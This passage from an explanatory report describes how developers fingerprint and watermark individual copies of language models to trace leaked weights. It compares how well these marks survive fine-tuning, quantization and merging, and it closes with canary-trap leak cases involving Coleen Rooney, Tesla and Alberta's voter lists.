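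Some codeword always scores best, even if the service runs an unrelated model, so the developer also checks whether the service's answers fit the marked copy better than the unmarked original, and ignores positions where they do not.

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of service. One returned only text, and the developer sent it eight prompts for each position, or 128 in all. The other also reported the probability of each possible next fragment, as some commercial services do for at least the most likely ones, and the developer sent it 256 prompts. Each kind had 240 trials, covering 16 copies of each of five models with prompts based on three collections of text. The developer recovered the complete codeword in 234 trials from text alone and in 239 with probabilities. The check did not mistake any of the unmarked originals for a marked copy.

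The text-only test is still query reading, because the developer chose the prompts. It could not have recovered the codeword from an article that someone else asked the model to write.

#### What the marks cost in quality

Liu and colleagues ran the same standard tests on the original models and the marked copies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after marking, averaged over three copies of each model.

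| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 67.6 → 65.0 | 25.8 → 27.4 | 52.6 → 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 39.3 → 38.9 | 29.4 → 27.7 | 45.7 → 38.3 |
| Moonlight | 67.4 → 62.7 | 55.8 → 49.9 | 42.4 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3 | 86.6 → 85.1 | 76.2 → 73.7 | 63.8 → 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 92.7 → 90.6 | 77.4 → 74.1 | 77.1 → 78.2 |

The marked copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average, and Liu and colleagues describe the loss as negligible. That is fair for some results but not for Moonlight's. Its accuracy fell by 4.7 points in mathematics (about one more wrong answer in every 21 problems) and 5.9 points in coding.

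Some scores rose, so part of the variation is probably chance. But mathematics scores fell for all five models and coding scores fell for four, which suggests that the marks somewhat reduce performance on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. The scores are also averages over three copies, so they don't show any differences between recipients. A developer should test each copy before shipping it, because one customer's combination of updates may work less well than another's.

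### Training in secret questions and answers

Nasery and colleagues' scheme gives each copy of a model a random selection of secret questions and answers. They also worked out how to choose these questions and answers so that a model can learn thousands of them.

The questions need to look ordinary, because a service could spot and block strings of random words, even though a model can easily memorize them without affecting its other answers. Nasery and colleagues pick one of the 10,000 most common English words and ask a language model to write a sentence beginning with it. The first 16 word fragments of that sentence become the secret question, and the answer is how the marked copy continues it.

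#### Choosing an answer just outside the likely set

Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are unusual but still make sense. Unmarked models would also give an answer that is too likely, and learning one that is too strange would change the model a lot and make its other answers worse.

One of their questions was "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Suppose the original model gives these probabilities for the next word:

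| Next word | Probability | Running total | Use as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 70% | 70% | Too likely |
| throughout | 12% | 82% | Too likely |
| as | 4% | 86% | Candidate |
| both | 2% | 88% | Candidate |
| not | 1% | 89% | Candidate |
| All other words | 11% | 100% | Too unlikely |

The developer goes down the list until the running total reaches 80%, rules out every word up to that point, and picks one of the next three at random. In the real example, the choice led to the sensible answer "as enzymes in the body". For a longer answer, the developer lets the model finish the sentence with its most likely words. Across all the questions, the original model gave the chosen first word an average probability of only 1.4%.

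Earlier methods paired an ordinary question with an unrelated answer. In one example, a sentence about proteins was followed by one about the architect Le Corbusier. Nasery and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 question-answer pairs. It averaged 61.1 across six standard tests when trained with their answers and 55.8 when trained with unrelated ones.

#### Training the pairs into each copy

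The developer trains each copy to make the secret answers more probable. Ordinary training would also change the rest of the model, so Nasery and colleagues use two safeguards. After each step, they replace every weight with a mixture of 25% of its new value and 75% of its original value, so a weight that the first step moves from 0.500 to 0.540 is set to 0.510. They also make a quarter of the training data ordinary text from the original model, to help preserve how the copy used to respond. With 1,024 pairs, the score was 61.1 with these safeguards and 58.0 without them.

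With both, even 24,576 pairs caused no significant drop in the scores of Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier method, which paired ordinary questions with unrelated answers, caused a significant drop after 256 pairs. Other models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families lost about 5% of their original score, so the loss depends on the model.

A developer needs many pairs partly because a service that recognizes a secret question can block it from then on. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each question works only once.

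The main drawback is that every recipient needs a separate training run, though the runs are short because the model usually learns the pairs after a few passes. Liu and colleagues' updates avoid these separate runs, and so does *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It trains a generator that turns a written description of a recipient's mark into a small weight update in one step. The developer can then mark a new copy without training the model again.

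#### Asking the questions

The developer picked each secret answer at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving it. Nasery and colleagues found that about ten questions were enough to separate marked models from unmarked ones with few errors. Ten answers can show that a service runs the developer's model, but identifying the recipient takes many more.

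A service can interfere with this test without changing the weights if it adds a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model reads before each user's question. Many services do this. In a model with 1,024 pairs, adding a system prompt reduced the share of secret answers the model returned from 99.2% to 55.1%. The share rose to 98.5% when Nasery and colleagues included a variety of system prompts in the training. Liu and colleagues tested their triggers on 16 copies each of two models, with five system prompts that were not in the training, and recovered every codeword.

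The service can also make the model choose its words more randomly, so that the secret answers appear less often. In Nasery and colleagues' tests, this degraded the model's ordinary answers faster than it hid the mark.

In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider an opponent who controls everything between the model and the user. This opponent can defeat a test that looks for an exact match by editing each answer before sending it. If the developer has to reveal a secret question and its answer in court, the opponent can also train the model to forget them.

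The method accepts answers that are similar to the expected ones and adds error correction. It also passes the questions through a separate program with a secret key, which is not in the model file, so an opponent cannot study it. The method confirmed ownership in every test on 12 models, while earlier methods failed completely once the opponent unlearned the question-answer pairs or altered the answers. It is designed to prove ownership, so the results do not show how well it would distinguish one recipient's copy from another's.

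### Reading ordinary text

Sometimes the developer has only text that someone else produced with the model, such as a batch of fake product reviews. The developer can then detect a mark only if its signal appears in everything the model writes.

KGW, a common watermark design, uses a secret key to select some of the vocabulary as favored words at each step and makes those words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can count the favored words and find more than chance would explain.

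A stronger signal is easier to detect but makes the writing worse. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that doubling the boost KGW gives to favored words raised the detector's chance of ranking a marked passage above an unmarked one from 84% to 99%. It also raised perplexity from 4.1 to 5.0.

Developers usually add this signal in the program that runs the model, after the model has calculated its probabilities. Anyone with the weights can leave out the signal by running them with a different program, so a signal meant to trace leaked copies has to be in the weights.

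One place to put the code is the last step of the model, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *b* is a list with one number for each word fragment. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to *b*, which makes some fragments slightly more likely and others less so. The developer can look for the noise in the model's text, although detection is strongest with the weights file, where the developer can subtract the original *b* and check whether the difference correlates with the noise. But many open models have no *b*, as OpenMarkX points out, so an added one would be easy to find and delete.

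*OpenStamp* (2026) avoids this problem by writing the signal into *W*, which every language model needs. *GaussMark* (2025) makes small random changes to the model's weights, then tests whether a passage is statistically related to those changes. Its watermark is somewhat harder to detect than some other text watermarks, but affects the quality of the writing much less.

#### Why text rarely identifies a recipient

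These signals are usually the same in every copy, but some newer text watermarks can carry a longer message. *HiMark* (2026) hides several bits in a passage, which can encode a user's identity, without altering the model. This approach suits a developer that runs the model itself, but it would not help trace a leaked copy, because whoever runs the copy could leave out the watermark.

Longer messages also need more text. When a 1,000-word passage carries a single yes-or-no signal, every word provides evidence for it, but when the passage carries a 24-bit identifier, each bit has only about 42 words. HiMark aims to make such messages readable even in short texts, but acknowledges that the evidence for each bit becomes fragile as the message grows.

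A developer could in principle put a different random signal into each recipient's weights and test a passage against all of them. The developer would need enough text to tell the right signal from every other recipient's, so the leaker would have to have published a good deal of text written with the leaked copy.

Unmarked text can also contain clues to which model wrote it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found that writing style and word choice could help distinguish even between versions of the same model that had each received a small weight update. Accuracy fell as the researchers altered the more obvious clues in the text. Recipient copies are probably harder to tell apart than these versions, because developers design recipient marks to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

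### Which kind of reading a leak allows

| | What the developer needs | What it can identify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reading | The leaked file, the original model and the codebook | The recipient's copy | Getting the file |
| Query reading | A running copy that accepts the developer's prompts | The recipient's copy | The service can block questions or change answers |
| Text reading | A long enough passage and the secret key | The model, but usually not the copy | Short or rewritten passages |

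When somebody posts the weights publicly, as in the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, the developer can download the file and use all three kinds of reading. It can read the weights directly, or run the model on its own computer and ask it secret questions without anyone changing the answers.

When a company secretly builds a product on a leaked copy, the developer can usually only query the product. To get the weights, the developer would have to buy a copy from whoever is passing them around or ask a court to order their disclosure. Liu and colleagues expect courts to grant such requests because, they say, obtaining the weights is common in commercial copyright disputes. Xiong and colleagues consider court-ordered disclosure impractical, since a dishonest company could claim to own a rival's model to get its weights.

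Their concern is reasonable, but a court could let an independent expert examine the file without giving it to the developer. A positive result from query reading would give the developer a stronger reason to ask for such an examination. A developer that expects disputes with commercial services should therefore include a mark that it can read through queries, rather than rely on reordering alone.

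If the developer has only the text, it will usually need other evidence to find the source. If the person with the leaked copy uses it privately and publishes nothing, the developer has no text to check for a mark.

A developer can combine these methods in one copy. For instance, it could add a recipient's updates to the weights and then reorder the weights, since reordering does not change what the model computes. If the file leaks, the developer would work out the order, put the weights back in their original places and then read the updates. If the developer can reach the model only through a service, the updates would still make the model respond to the triggers. If both marks identified the same recipient, the developer could also compare the two readings.

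## Whether marks survive fine-tuning, quantization and merging

Most of the readings described so far used copies exactly as the developer had made them, but leaked models seldom stay unchanged. For example, users fine-tuned and merged the quantized Miqu. People usually make such changes for practical reasons, without thinking about marks, so a mark that survives them may still fail against someone trying to remove it.

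How well a mark lasts depends on the change to the model and on how the developer reads the mark. Published tests count three different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For weight reading, researchers count the codeword symbols they recover. For query reading, they usually count the secret answers the altered model still gives. For text reading, they count the marked passages a detector flags when set to wrongly flag one unmarked passage in a hundred. This last figure is the *detection rate*, and an unmarked model would score 1%.

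### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the training examples. A customer's examples will not contain a secret trigger, so the training never directly works against the hidden response to it. The response can still fade, because fine-tuning changes weights that the response shares with other behavior. A text watermark is more vulnerable because it affects every sentence the model writes. The training examples are ordinary text without the watermark, so each one pushes the model back toward unmarked writing.

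In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) put a strong GaussMark watermark, which consists of small random changes to the weights, into Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They then trained the model on web text. The detection rate fell from 97% to 89% after 200 steps and to 73% after 1,000. Over the same period, the training also repaired some of the watermark's damage to the model's writing, lowering perplexity from 5.79 to 5.37, against 4.92 for the unmarked model.

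A developer who has the file can expect an additive mark to last longer. To read such a mark, Liu and colleagues estimate a coefficient for each small update, which is close to one if the update is present. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by an amount *D*. The coefficient for an update *U* then becomes approximately

1 + (*D* · *U*) / (*U* · *U*)

where the dot means multiplying two tables number by number and adding up the products. If *D* has nothing to do with *U*, the positive and negative products largely cancel. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a change ten times as large as the update would typically shift the coefficient by 10/4,096, or about 0.002. Real fine-tuning is not random, so the shift could be larger, but it would have to be about 200 times larger to move a coefficient halfway to zero.

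Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuned copies by checking whether the triggers still activated the right experts, and did not report these coefficients for them. They retrained only the routers and the attention weights, which contain the updates, and not the experts. Afterward they could still read at least 98% of the symbols from the experts, and all of them by querying the model. At 98%, all 16 symbols of a codeword are correct about 72% of the time, and one wrong symbol seldom matters when so few of the possible codewords are in use.

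This test was small. Training ran for 300 steps with two examples in each, or at most 600 examples, while a customer adapting a model to its own business may use a hundred times as many. The result shows that brief fine-tuning doesn't destroy the mark, but it is weak evidence about more extensive fine-tuning.

#### Secret questions after fine-tuning

Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked copies of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. They counted a question-answer pair as kept only if the secret answer was still the model's most likely answer. Their pairs lasted better than those from two earlier designs that used random answers, perhaps because their plausible answers needed a smaller change to the model.

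A trace can still work after fine-tuning erases many of the pairs. If a copy holds 500 pairs and fine-tuning erases 80% of them, the developer still gets 100 secret answers. With the assignment rate of 0.243 that Nasery and colleagues used, an innocent copy holds about 24 of those 100 pairs. Even among 2,000 innocent copies, the highest score would probably be about 40. The gap is wide because forgetting lowers every copy's score in the same proportion. This assumes that a model that has forgotten a pair rarely gives the secret answer by accident.

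In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their marks under much heavier training. They edited the weights directly to write ten short question-and-answer pairs, such as "MODEL OWNER" and "MICROSOFT", into a few layers of each of four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on three instruction collections, going through 45,000 to 156,000 examples. Some runs changed all the weights, while others used LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. After fine-tuning, they asked each model every question ten times.

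| Way of adding the pairs | Secret answers before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPEdit's direct edits | 100% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Training on scrambled text | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| Ordinary training on natural pairs | 73% | 78% | 74% |
| Training on rarely used word fragments | 90% | 25% | 33% |

After full fine-tuning, the method in the last row kept every secret answer in Llama 2 7B and none in the other three models, so an average over several models would have misled a developer about any one of them.

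FPEdit is an ownership mark. A developer could write different pairs into each recipient's copy, but Wang and colleagues did not test how well that would tell recipients apart.

#### Text signals after fine-tuning

Text signals did much worse. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write with the KGW watermark, which favors certain words. They then fine-tuned the marked model separately on German, mathematics and French. The table gives the detection rate for text in three domains.

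| Fine-tuned on | English text | German text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| German | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |
| French | 52.0% | 42.2% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning on German damaged the mark most in German text, as the explanation above predicts. Scores on mathematics were low whatever the fine-tuning data, probably because the next step of a calculation leaves little choice of words for the watermark to influence. The German and French runs each covered roughly 58,000 examples twice, nearly 200 times as many as Liu and colleagues used.

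*OpenStamp* reports milder losses. After the researchers fine-tuned a marked Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, they still detected the mark in every news passage and in 70% of answers to instructions. For a version of KGW trained into the same model, much like the one Scharff and colleagues used, the rates after fine-tuning were 95% and 9%.

Scharff and colleagues found only about 35% on English text after fine-tuning on German or mathematical text, so the two studies differ on how well the signal survives outside the tuned domain. They used different models and training data, and neither separates the effects of the two. In both studies, the signal weakened most in the kind of text the new owner wants the model to write, which is also the text a developer is most likely to find.

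A mark is more likely to survive fine-tuning if it starts out stronger. MarkTune trains a model to strengthen its own GaussMark signal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned marked models with LoRA, this signal faded about as fast as two other marks, but because it started stronger, it was still much stronger after 1,500 steps. They did not try full fine-tuning on the finished MarkTune model.

Longer passages can make up for part of a mark's lost strength. Zhao and colleagues detected their mark in 41% of 50-word passages, 96% of 200-word passages and 99% of 500-word passages. A detector's score grows roughly with the square root of passage length, so a mark at half strength needs about four times as much text for the same certainty.

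### Quantization

Rounding erases some small differences between copies but enlarges others, when the two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.05, for instance, 0.123 and 0.127 become 0.10 and 0.15, so a difference of 0.004 grows to 0.05.

If a mark shifts each weight by 0.004, and quantization rounds evenly spread weights in steps of 0.05, the mark changes the rounded value of 0.004/0.05, or 8%, of them. Each of those values changes by 0.05, so the average change across all the weights is still 0.004. Rounding therefore adds noise to the mark without shrinking it on average. The noise in a single weight is typically about 0.014, several times the size of the mark, but averaging over a million weights reduces it to about 0.00001.

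Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. They rounded the attention weights with three common methods and read the file afterward.

- At 4 bits per weight they recovered every symbol with all three methods. With the two more careful ones, GPTQ and SpinQuant, perplexity rose by at most about 3%.
- At 3 bits they again recovered everything, except that SpinQuant cost one model, Qwen3, about 5% of its symbols.
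- At 2 bits they still recovered every symbol after GPTQ or plain rounding, but the models were useless. Perplexity had risen by nearly 800% in the best case. After SpinQuant, they could read only 2% to 34% of the symbols.

SpinQuant rotates the weights before rounding them, so the developer has to work out the rotation before looking for the mark. That is probably much harder when the weights are rounded to 2 bits. Nobody would want to use models rounded this coarsely, so failing to find the mark in them matters little in practice.

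Query reading is less protected from quantization because it depends on the rounded model's behavior. It still recovered every symbol after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ or SpinQuant. After plain rounding to 4 bits, the worst result was 84%, or between 13 and 14 of the 16 symbols. That would usually be enough to identify the source, since the chance that any of 10,000 innocent recipients matches 13 or more positions is about 4% if all four possible symbols are equally likely.

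These tests rounded either the attention weights or the routers and left the rest of the model at full precision. Someone who wants to fit a model onto a smaller machine would round nearly everything. That makes little difference when reading the mark from the weight file, since the updates are all in the attention weights. When reading it by querying the model, the extra rounding would move the model further from the original and might make its answers harder to read.

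Secret questions still worked well after quantization in Wang and colleagues' tests. Averaged over their four models, FPEdit's share of secret answers fell from 100% to 99.8% at 8 bits and 99.5% at 4 bits. The scrambled-text method's share fell from 94% to 90% at 4 bits.

Results conflict on how much quantization weakens text signals. *OpenStamp* found almost no effect, with its own signal detected at a rate of 99.8% or higher at both 8 and 4 bits. GaussMark's detection rate went from 85% to 84% in Llama 2 7B at 8 bits, and from 75% to 70% in Mistral 7B. With about 500 passages per test, a difference of a point or two could be chance. Zhao and colleagues saw a much larger drop for MarkTune in Qwen3-4B-Base, from 96.4% to 75.4% at 8 bits, while perplexity rose only from 5.04 to 5.27.

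MarkTune builds on GaussMark, so its much larger loss is surprising. The smaller model may be one reason. Another may be that MarkTune starts from a weaker random change and then strengthens the signal through many fine adjustments, which rounding could disturb more easily. No published test separates these explanations. A developer relying on a text signal should measure it after rounding, because ordinary users often choose eight bits.

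### Merging

Merging weakens a mark in a predictable way. Call the developer's unmarked weights *W* and the recipient's mark *M*, so that the recipient's copy is *W* + *M*. Somebody averages this copy with the unmarked original and gives the copy a share *a* of the result:

*a*(*W* + *M*) + (1 − *a*)*W* = *W* + *aM*

Merging a marked copy with the original weights *W*, in proportions *a* and 1 − *a*, leaves *W* unchanged and scales the mark by *a*. If a weight was 0.50 in the original and 0.52 in the marked copy, an equal merge gives 0.51, which halves the mark's shift from 0.02 to 0.01. A developer who subtracts the original from the merged model will find that each of the mark's coefficients that was 1 is now *a*.

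The file can therefore still show the mark clearly. With a share of 0.4, the coefficients would be about 0.4 for the updates in the copy and close to zero for the rest. But Liu and colleagues count an update as present only if its coefficient is at least 0.5, so their procedure would detect none of them. A developer can use a lower cut-off, as long as it chooses one before it has a suspect file to test.

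The coefficients can also distinguish a diluted mark from pooled copies. Each recipient's copy has exactly one symbol at each position, so the coefficients at a position add up to the share of the merged weights that came from marked copies.

| Coefficients for the four symbols at one position | Sum | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | One recipient's copy, not merged |
| 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0 | 1 | Two recipients' copies, merged 40 to 60 |
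| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | One recipient's copy, with 60% unmarked weights |
| 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | Two recipients' copies, with 60% unmarked weights |

The developer would need to compare all the positions, because two recipients may have the same symbol at any one position. Liu and colleagues tested only averages of their own marked copies, not merges with the unmarked original or an outside model, so the lower two rows are based only on the arithmetic.

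#### What the leaked copy can merge with

The unmarked original of a restricted model should be hard to get because the developer keeps it private. If someone merges a leaked copy with another model, that model is likely to be one of two kinds.

Some merges will combine versions that people have fine-tuned from the same leaked copy. These versions all carry the mark, so averaging their weights leaves it at full strength. If *W* is the unmarked weights, *M* is the mark, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the changes from two rounds of fine-tuning, the merged weights are *W* + *M* + *aF*₁ + (1 − *a*)*F*₂, where *a* is the first version's share of the average.

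Some merge partners will be outside relatives of the leaked model, if the developer built its restricted model on a public one. Mistral retrained Miqu from Llama 2, for example, and many community models also descend from Llama 2. Merging with one of them dilutes the mark and moves the weights partway back toward the public ancestor's. The difference between the ancestor's weights and the restricted model's is far larger than the mark, but the developer has the ancestor's weights too and can include them in the calculation.

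Luan and colleagues designed a mark that relies on reordering a model's neurons. Averaging a reordered file with a model in the usual order would combine unrelated neurons, so a careless merge should ruin the model before it hides the mark.

#### When the behavior disappears first

A mark that the developer detects through the model's behavior can disappear from that behavior while remaining in the weight file. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects an expert only if its score is high enough. Suppose the marked expert needs four more points to be selected, and the full mark adds ten. If half the mark remains after merging, it adds about five points and the expert is selected, but if only 30% remains, it adds about three and the expert is not. In a real model, the effect passes through many layers and will not be exactly proportional. Secret answers have the same kind of threshold,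 because a model can switch to an ordinary answer as soon as that answer becomes more likely.

Wang and colleagues found a sharp drop like this when they merged a marked Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained for conversation.

| Share of the marked model | FPEdit's direct edits | Training on scrambled text | Training on rarely used word fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
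| 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 31% | 100% |
| 70% | 58% | 25% | 100% |

FPEdit lost one point when the marked model's share of the merge fell from 90% to 80%, and another 41 points when it fell to 70%. The researchers did not test lower shares, although equal merges are common. The last method survived every merge, probably because the unmarked model uses the method's word fragments so little that its weights barely interfere with the mark. However, full fine-tuning erased that mark completely in three of four models, and a service can easily filter out the method's strange questions.

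Text signals fade more gradually, and for GaussMark a simple dilution calculation comes close to the measured loss. Its detector scores each passage, and scores for unmarked text follow the standard normal distribution, so a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.33. Scharff and colleagues detected 89% of passages from a marked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which implies a typical score of about 3.55. Halving the mark would halve that score to 1.78, and about 29% of passages would pass the threshold. When they merged the model equally with its unmarked original, they detected about 34%.

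After an equal merge, MarkTune's detection rate in Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 96.4% to 58.4%, which is still higher than the roughly 40% that the same calculation predicts. Scharff and colleagues measured much larger falls for two other text watermarks, from 88% to about 7% and from 90% to about 2%. A mark's effect on the text can therefore shrink much faster than its size in the weights.

The merging method also matters. The results so far come from straight averaging or SLERP, which moves along an arc between the two models. TIES, another popular method, drops the smaller changes and keeps the larger ones. Scharff and colleagues still detected the ordinary KGW mark in 80% of English passages after an equal TIES merge with the unmarked original.

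#### Training a mark to withstand merging

Scharff and colleagues also tried to prepare a text watermark for merging. At each training step they temporarily blended the marked model with the unmarked original, giving the marked model a random share between 10% and 100%. They then adjusted the marked model so that the blend would write watermarked text. This raised the detection rate after SLERP merges by 25 percentage points on average, and by 51 at best.

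One test imitates a common hobbyist practice by fine-tuning one copy of a marked model on mathematics and another on German, then merging the two in equal proportions. The table compares the merged model with the better of its two parents.

| Text | Ordinary training, parent → merged | Training against merging, parent → merged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% → 35% | 36% → 47% |
| German | 41% → 22% | 40% → 70% |
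| Mathematics | 25% → 8% | 29% → 53% |

In the right-hand column, merging restored part of what fine-tuning had removed. Merging halves each parent's fine-tuning changes but keeps the mark they share at full strength. This should also help the ordinary watermark, but it did not, so the arithmetic may not be reliable when the developer checks for a mark in the model's behavior.

Training the watermark to survive merging took about six hours on eight graphics chips, compared with about four hours on four for the ordinary version. It hardly helped against fine-tuning alone, raising the detection rate in German after German fine-tuning from 14% to 17%. Both versions also made the model's writing worse. English perplexity rose from 3.81 to 5.39 with the ordinary watermark and 5.69 with the one trained against merging. The share of school mathematics problems solved fell from 85.0% to 82.5% and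 81.9%, respectively.

### A test before release

A mark that can be read perfectly in unaltered copies may still be lost when the weights are changed. Liu and colleagues trained their updates to push the marked expert well above the score it needs. When they cut that safety margin to a fifth, they could still read every symbol in unaltered copies, just as they could with the full margin. After plain rounding, however, they could read only 20% of the symbols from the experts, compared with 94% with the full margin.

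The published results give a rough idea of what to expect from each kind of reading.

| Change | What the test counted | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 300 short steps | Symbols read from the experts | Liu and colleagues | 100% | At least 98% |
| Fine-tuning, 45,000 or more examples | Secret answers | Wang and colleagues | 100% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on German | German passages detected | Scharff and colleagues | 99% | 14% |
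| Rounding to 4 bits | Symbols read from the file | Liu and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | Secret answers | Wang and colleagues | 100% | 99.5% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Passages detected | Zhao and colleagues | 96% | 75% |
| Merging, marked share 70% | Secret answers | Wang and colleagues | 100% | 58% |
| Merging, marked share 50% | Passages detected | Zhao and colleagues | 96% | 58% |
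| Merging with an unmarked model | Symbols read from the file | No published test | | |

A developer can check its own scheme in five steps before it hands out the first copy.

1. Make about 20 copies with codewords drawn in the usual way. Add the unmarked original as a control, along with the public ancestor if the model has one.
2. Alter each copy in about 15 ways that recipients might choose. Round the whole model to 8 bits and to 4. Fine-tune it on at least 50,000 examples from one specialty, once with LoRA and once on all the weights. Merge it with the unmarked original at marked shares of 75%, 50% and 25%, and with a public relative if there is one. Then combine the changes, for example by fine-tuning a copy, merging it equally and rounding the result to 4 bits.
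3. Run standard tests on each altered model. If a change has ruined the model, the loss of the mark is no great concern.
4. Give the altered files to somebody who does not know which is which. That person reads each one from the file, through queries and from a long sample of its text, using cut-offs that the developer fixed beforehand.
5. Record whether each reading gives the right recipient, no recipient or a wrong one.

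Merging a marked model with its unmarked original is a simple substitute for testing the mark on more complicated histories. Scharff and colleagues compared this merge with chains of merges among marked models, matching the share that came from the unaltered marked model. The simple merge gave the lower detection rate in 93% of the settings they compared, so a text signal that survives it will usually survive the longer chain too. The exceptions were in mathematics. The substitute does not work for TIES merging, which left the mark stronger after the simple merge than after the chain.

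When people merge a model repeatedly, its shares in each merge multiply. Two equal merges with unmarked models leave the mark at a quarter of its strength and three leave an eighth, so the test should go down to 25%.

If a reading names nobody, the developer can't use it to trace the leak. A wrong name is worse, so the developer should count wrong names separately and find the cause of even one before release. Testing 20 copies, each altered in 15 ways, gives 300 readings. If none of them gives a wrong name, the true rate of wrong names is probably below 1%, because the usual 95% upper limit after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, since 15 versions of the same copy are not independent trials.

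The developer can also use the results to work out what it will need after a leak. If the mark can be read from the file after every merge but can't be read through queries at a share of 50%, a leaked copy behind a commercial service may give no usable answer to the secret prompts, and the developer will have to obtain the file. If the text signal fails after one round of fine-tuning, the developer should not count on tracing anyone from published text.

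## Deliberately different versions as leak tests

A hidden mark must be too small to affect the model, which is one reason merging or fine-tuning can erase it. A developer can instead make copies differ in ways that are easy to see. A *canary variant* is a deliberately different version given to one recipient or group, so that if it leaks, the leak can be traced to them.

Intelligence agencies used the method on documents long before Tom Clancy named it the *canary trap* in *Patriot Games* (1987). Suppose a manager suspects three colleagues of talking to a newspaper and tells each a different launch date (May 3, May 10 or May 17). If the newspaper prints May 10, the second colleague is the likely source. The trap works only if the newspaper couldn't have learned the date elsewhere, the leaker repeats it, and the manager remembers who heard which date.

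Reading a recipient's code requires the codebook and usually the original model. Anyone who knows what to look for can recognize a canary variant, which makes the evidence easy to explain to a court or a customer. But a recipient can also notice the difference and then hide or imitate it.

### Rooney's test of one follower

Coleen Rooney, the wife of the English footballer Wayne Rooney, suspected that somebody was passing posts from her private Instagram account to The Sun. Press Gazette reports that, by her account, she posted three false stories that only one follower could see, and the newspaper published them. In October 2019 she announced that the follower was "Rebekah Vardy's account". Vardy, the wife of another footballer, sued for libel.

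Rooney had named an account, and argued that her post meant only that there were reasonable grounds to suspect Vardy. But Warby (2020), in *Vardy v Rooney*, ruled before the trial that the post accused Vardy herself of regularly informing The Sun. Rooney therefore had to prove that accusation, which the trap alone could not do.

According to the High Court's *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), an official summary of the judgment, the judge dismissed Vardy's claim because Rooney's accusation was substantially true. The judge found that Vardy was party to the disclosure of eight posts, including the planted stories about choosing a baby's sex and a flooded basement, but not the third planted story, about Rooney returning to television. The judge also found that Vardy's agent, Caroline Watt, had probably passed on the information, and that Vardy "knew of, condoned and was actively engaged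 in this process".

Much of the evidence came from sources other than the trap. The judge compared Vardy's testimony with messages from the time and found significant parts of it not credible. Vardy and Watt had also lost their original WhatsApp conversation, and the judge concluded that its loss was deliberate.

The High Court rejected Rooney's alternative defense, that publishing the accusation was in the public interest. It found that her belief in this was unreasonable, in particular because she had given Vardy no chance to respond. A developer therefore has a good reason to show a recipient the evidence before naming that recipient in public.

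### Tesla's emails

The Intercept (2022) describes two stories about leaks at the carmaker Tesla that are easy to confuse. In 2008 a blog published an insider's letter about Tesla's shortage of cash, and an employee apologized for it four days later. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, later wrote that Tesla had found the leaker by sending everyone the same email, each copy with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences.

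That method could have worked, since nine sentences allow 512 versions and Tesla reportedly had fewer than 400 employees. But Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography attributes the discovery to printer logs, and The Sunday Times and the website Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier. Because these accounts conflict with Musk's, his claim is weak evidence that a canary trap caught anyone.

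In the other story, which Gawker reported in 2009, Musk sent employees slightly different versions of an email that he expected somebody to leak, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. The trap failed because Tesla's general counsel apparently then forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could compare it with theirs and see the differences, and anyone who wanted to leak the email could safely use the lawyer's version.

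Different wording survives retyping, which destroys a pattern of spaces, but the test failed when a colleague shared one recipient's version with others. The same thing could happen at a model developer if a support engineer, asked to replace a damaged download, sent one customer's file to several others. Everyone who supplies copies has to know that they differ, or use a system that sends each customer the right one automatically.

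### Alberta's voter lists

A 2026 case is closer to a leak of model weights because it involved a large file that an agency had given to approved recipients under conditions. Elections Alberta, which runs the Canadian province's elections, gives political parties copies of the voter list. Its lawyer told a court that each copy includes its own fake names, Global News reported.

In April, an anonymous tip led investigators to a searchable online database run by the Centurion Project, a group that supports Alberta's separation from Canada. The database held the names and addresses of nearly three million voters. Investigators found fake names in it that matched those in the copy of the voter list Elections Alberta had given the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025. They did not need the group's files to trace the leak, much as a developer can identify a leaked model by sending it prompts.

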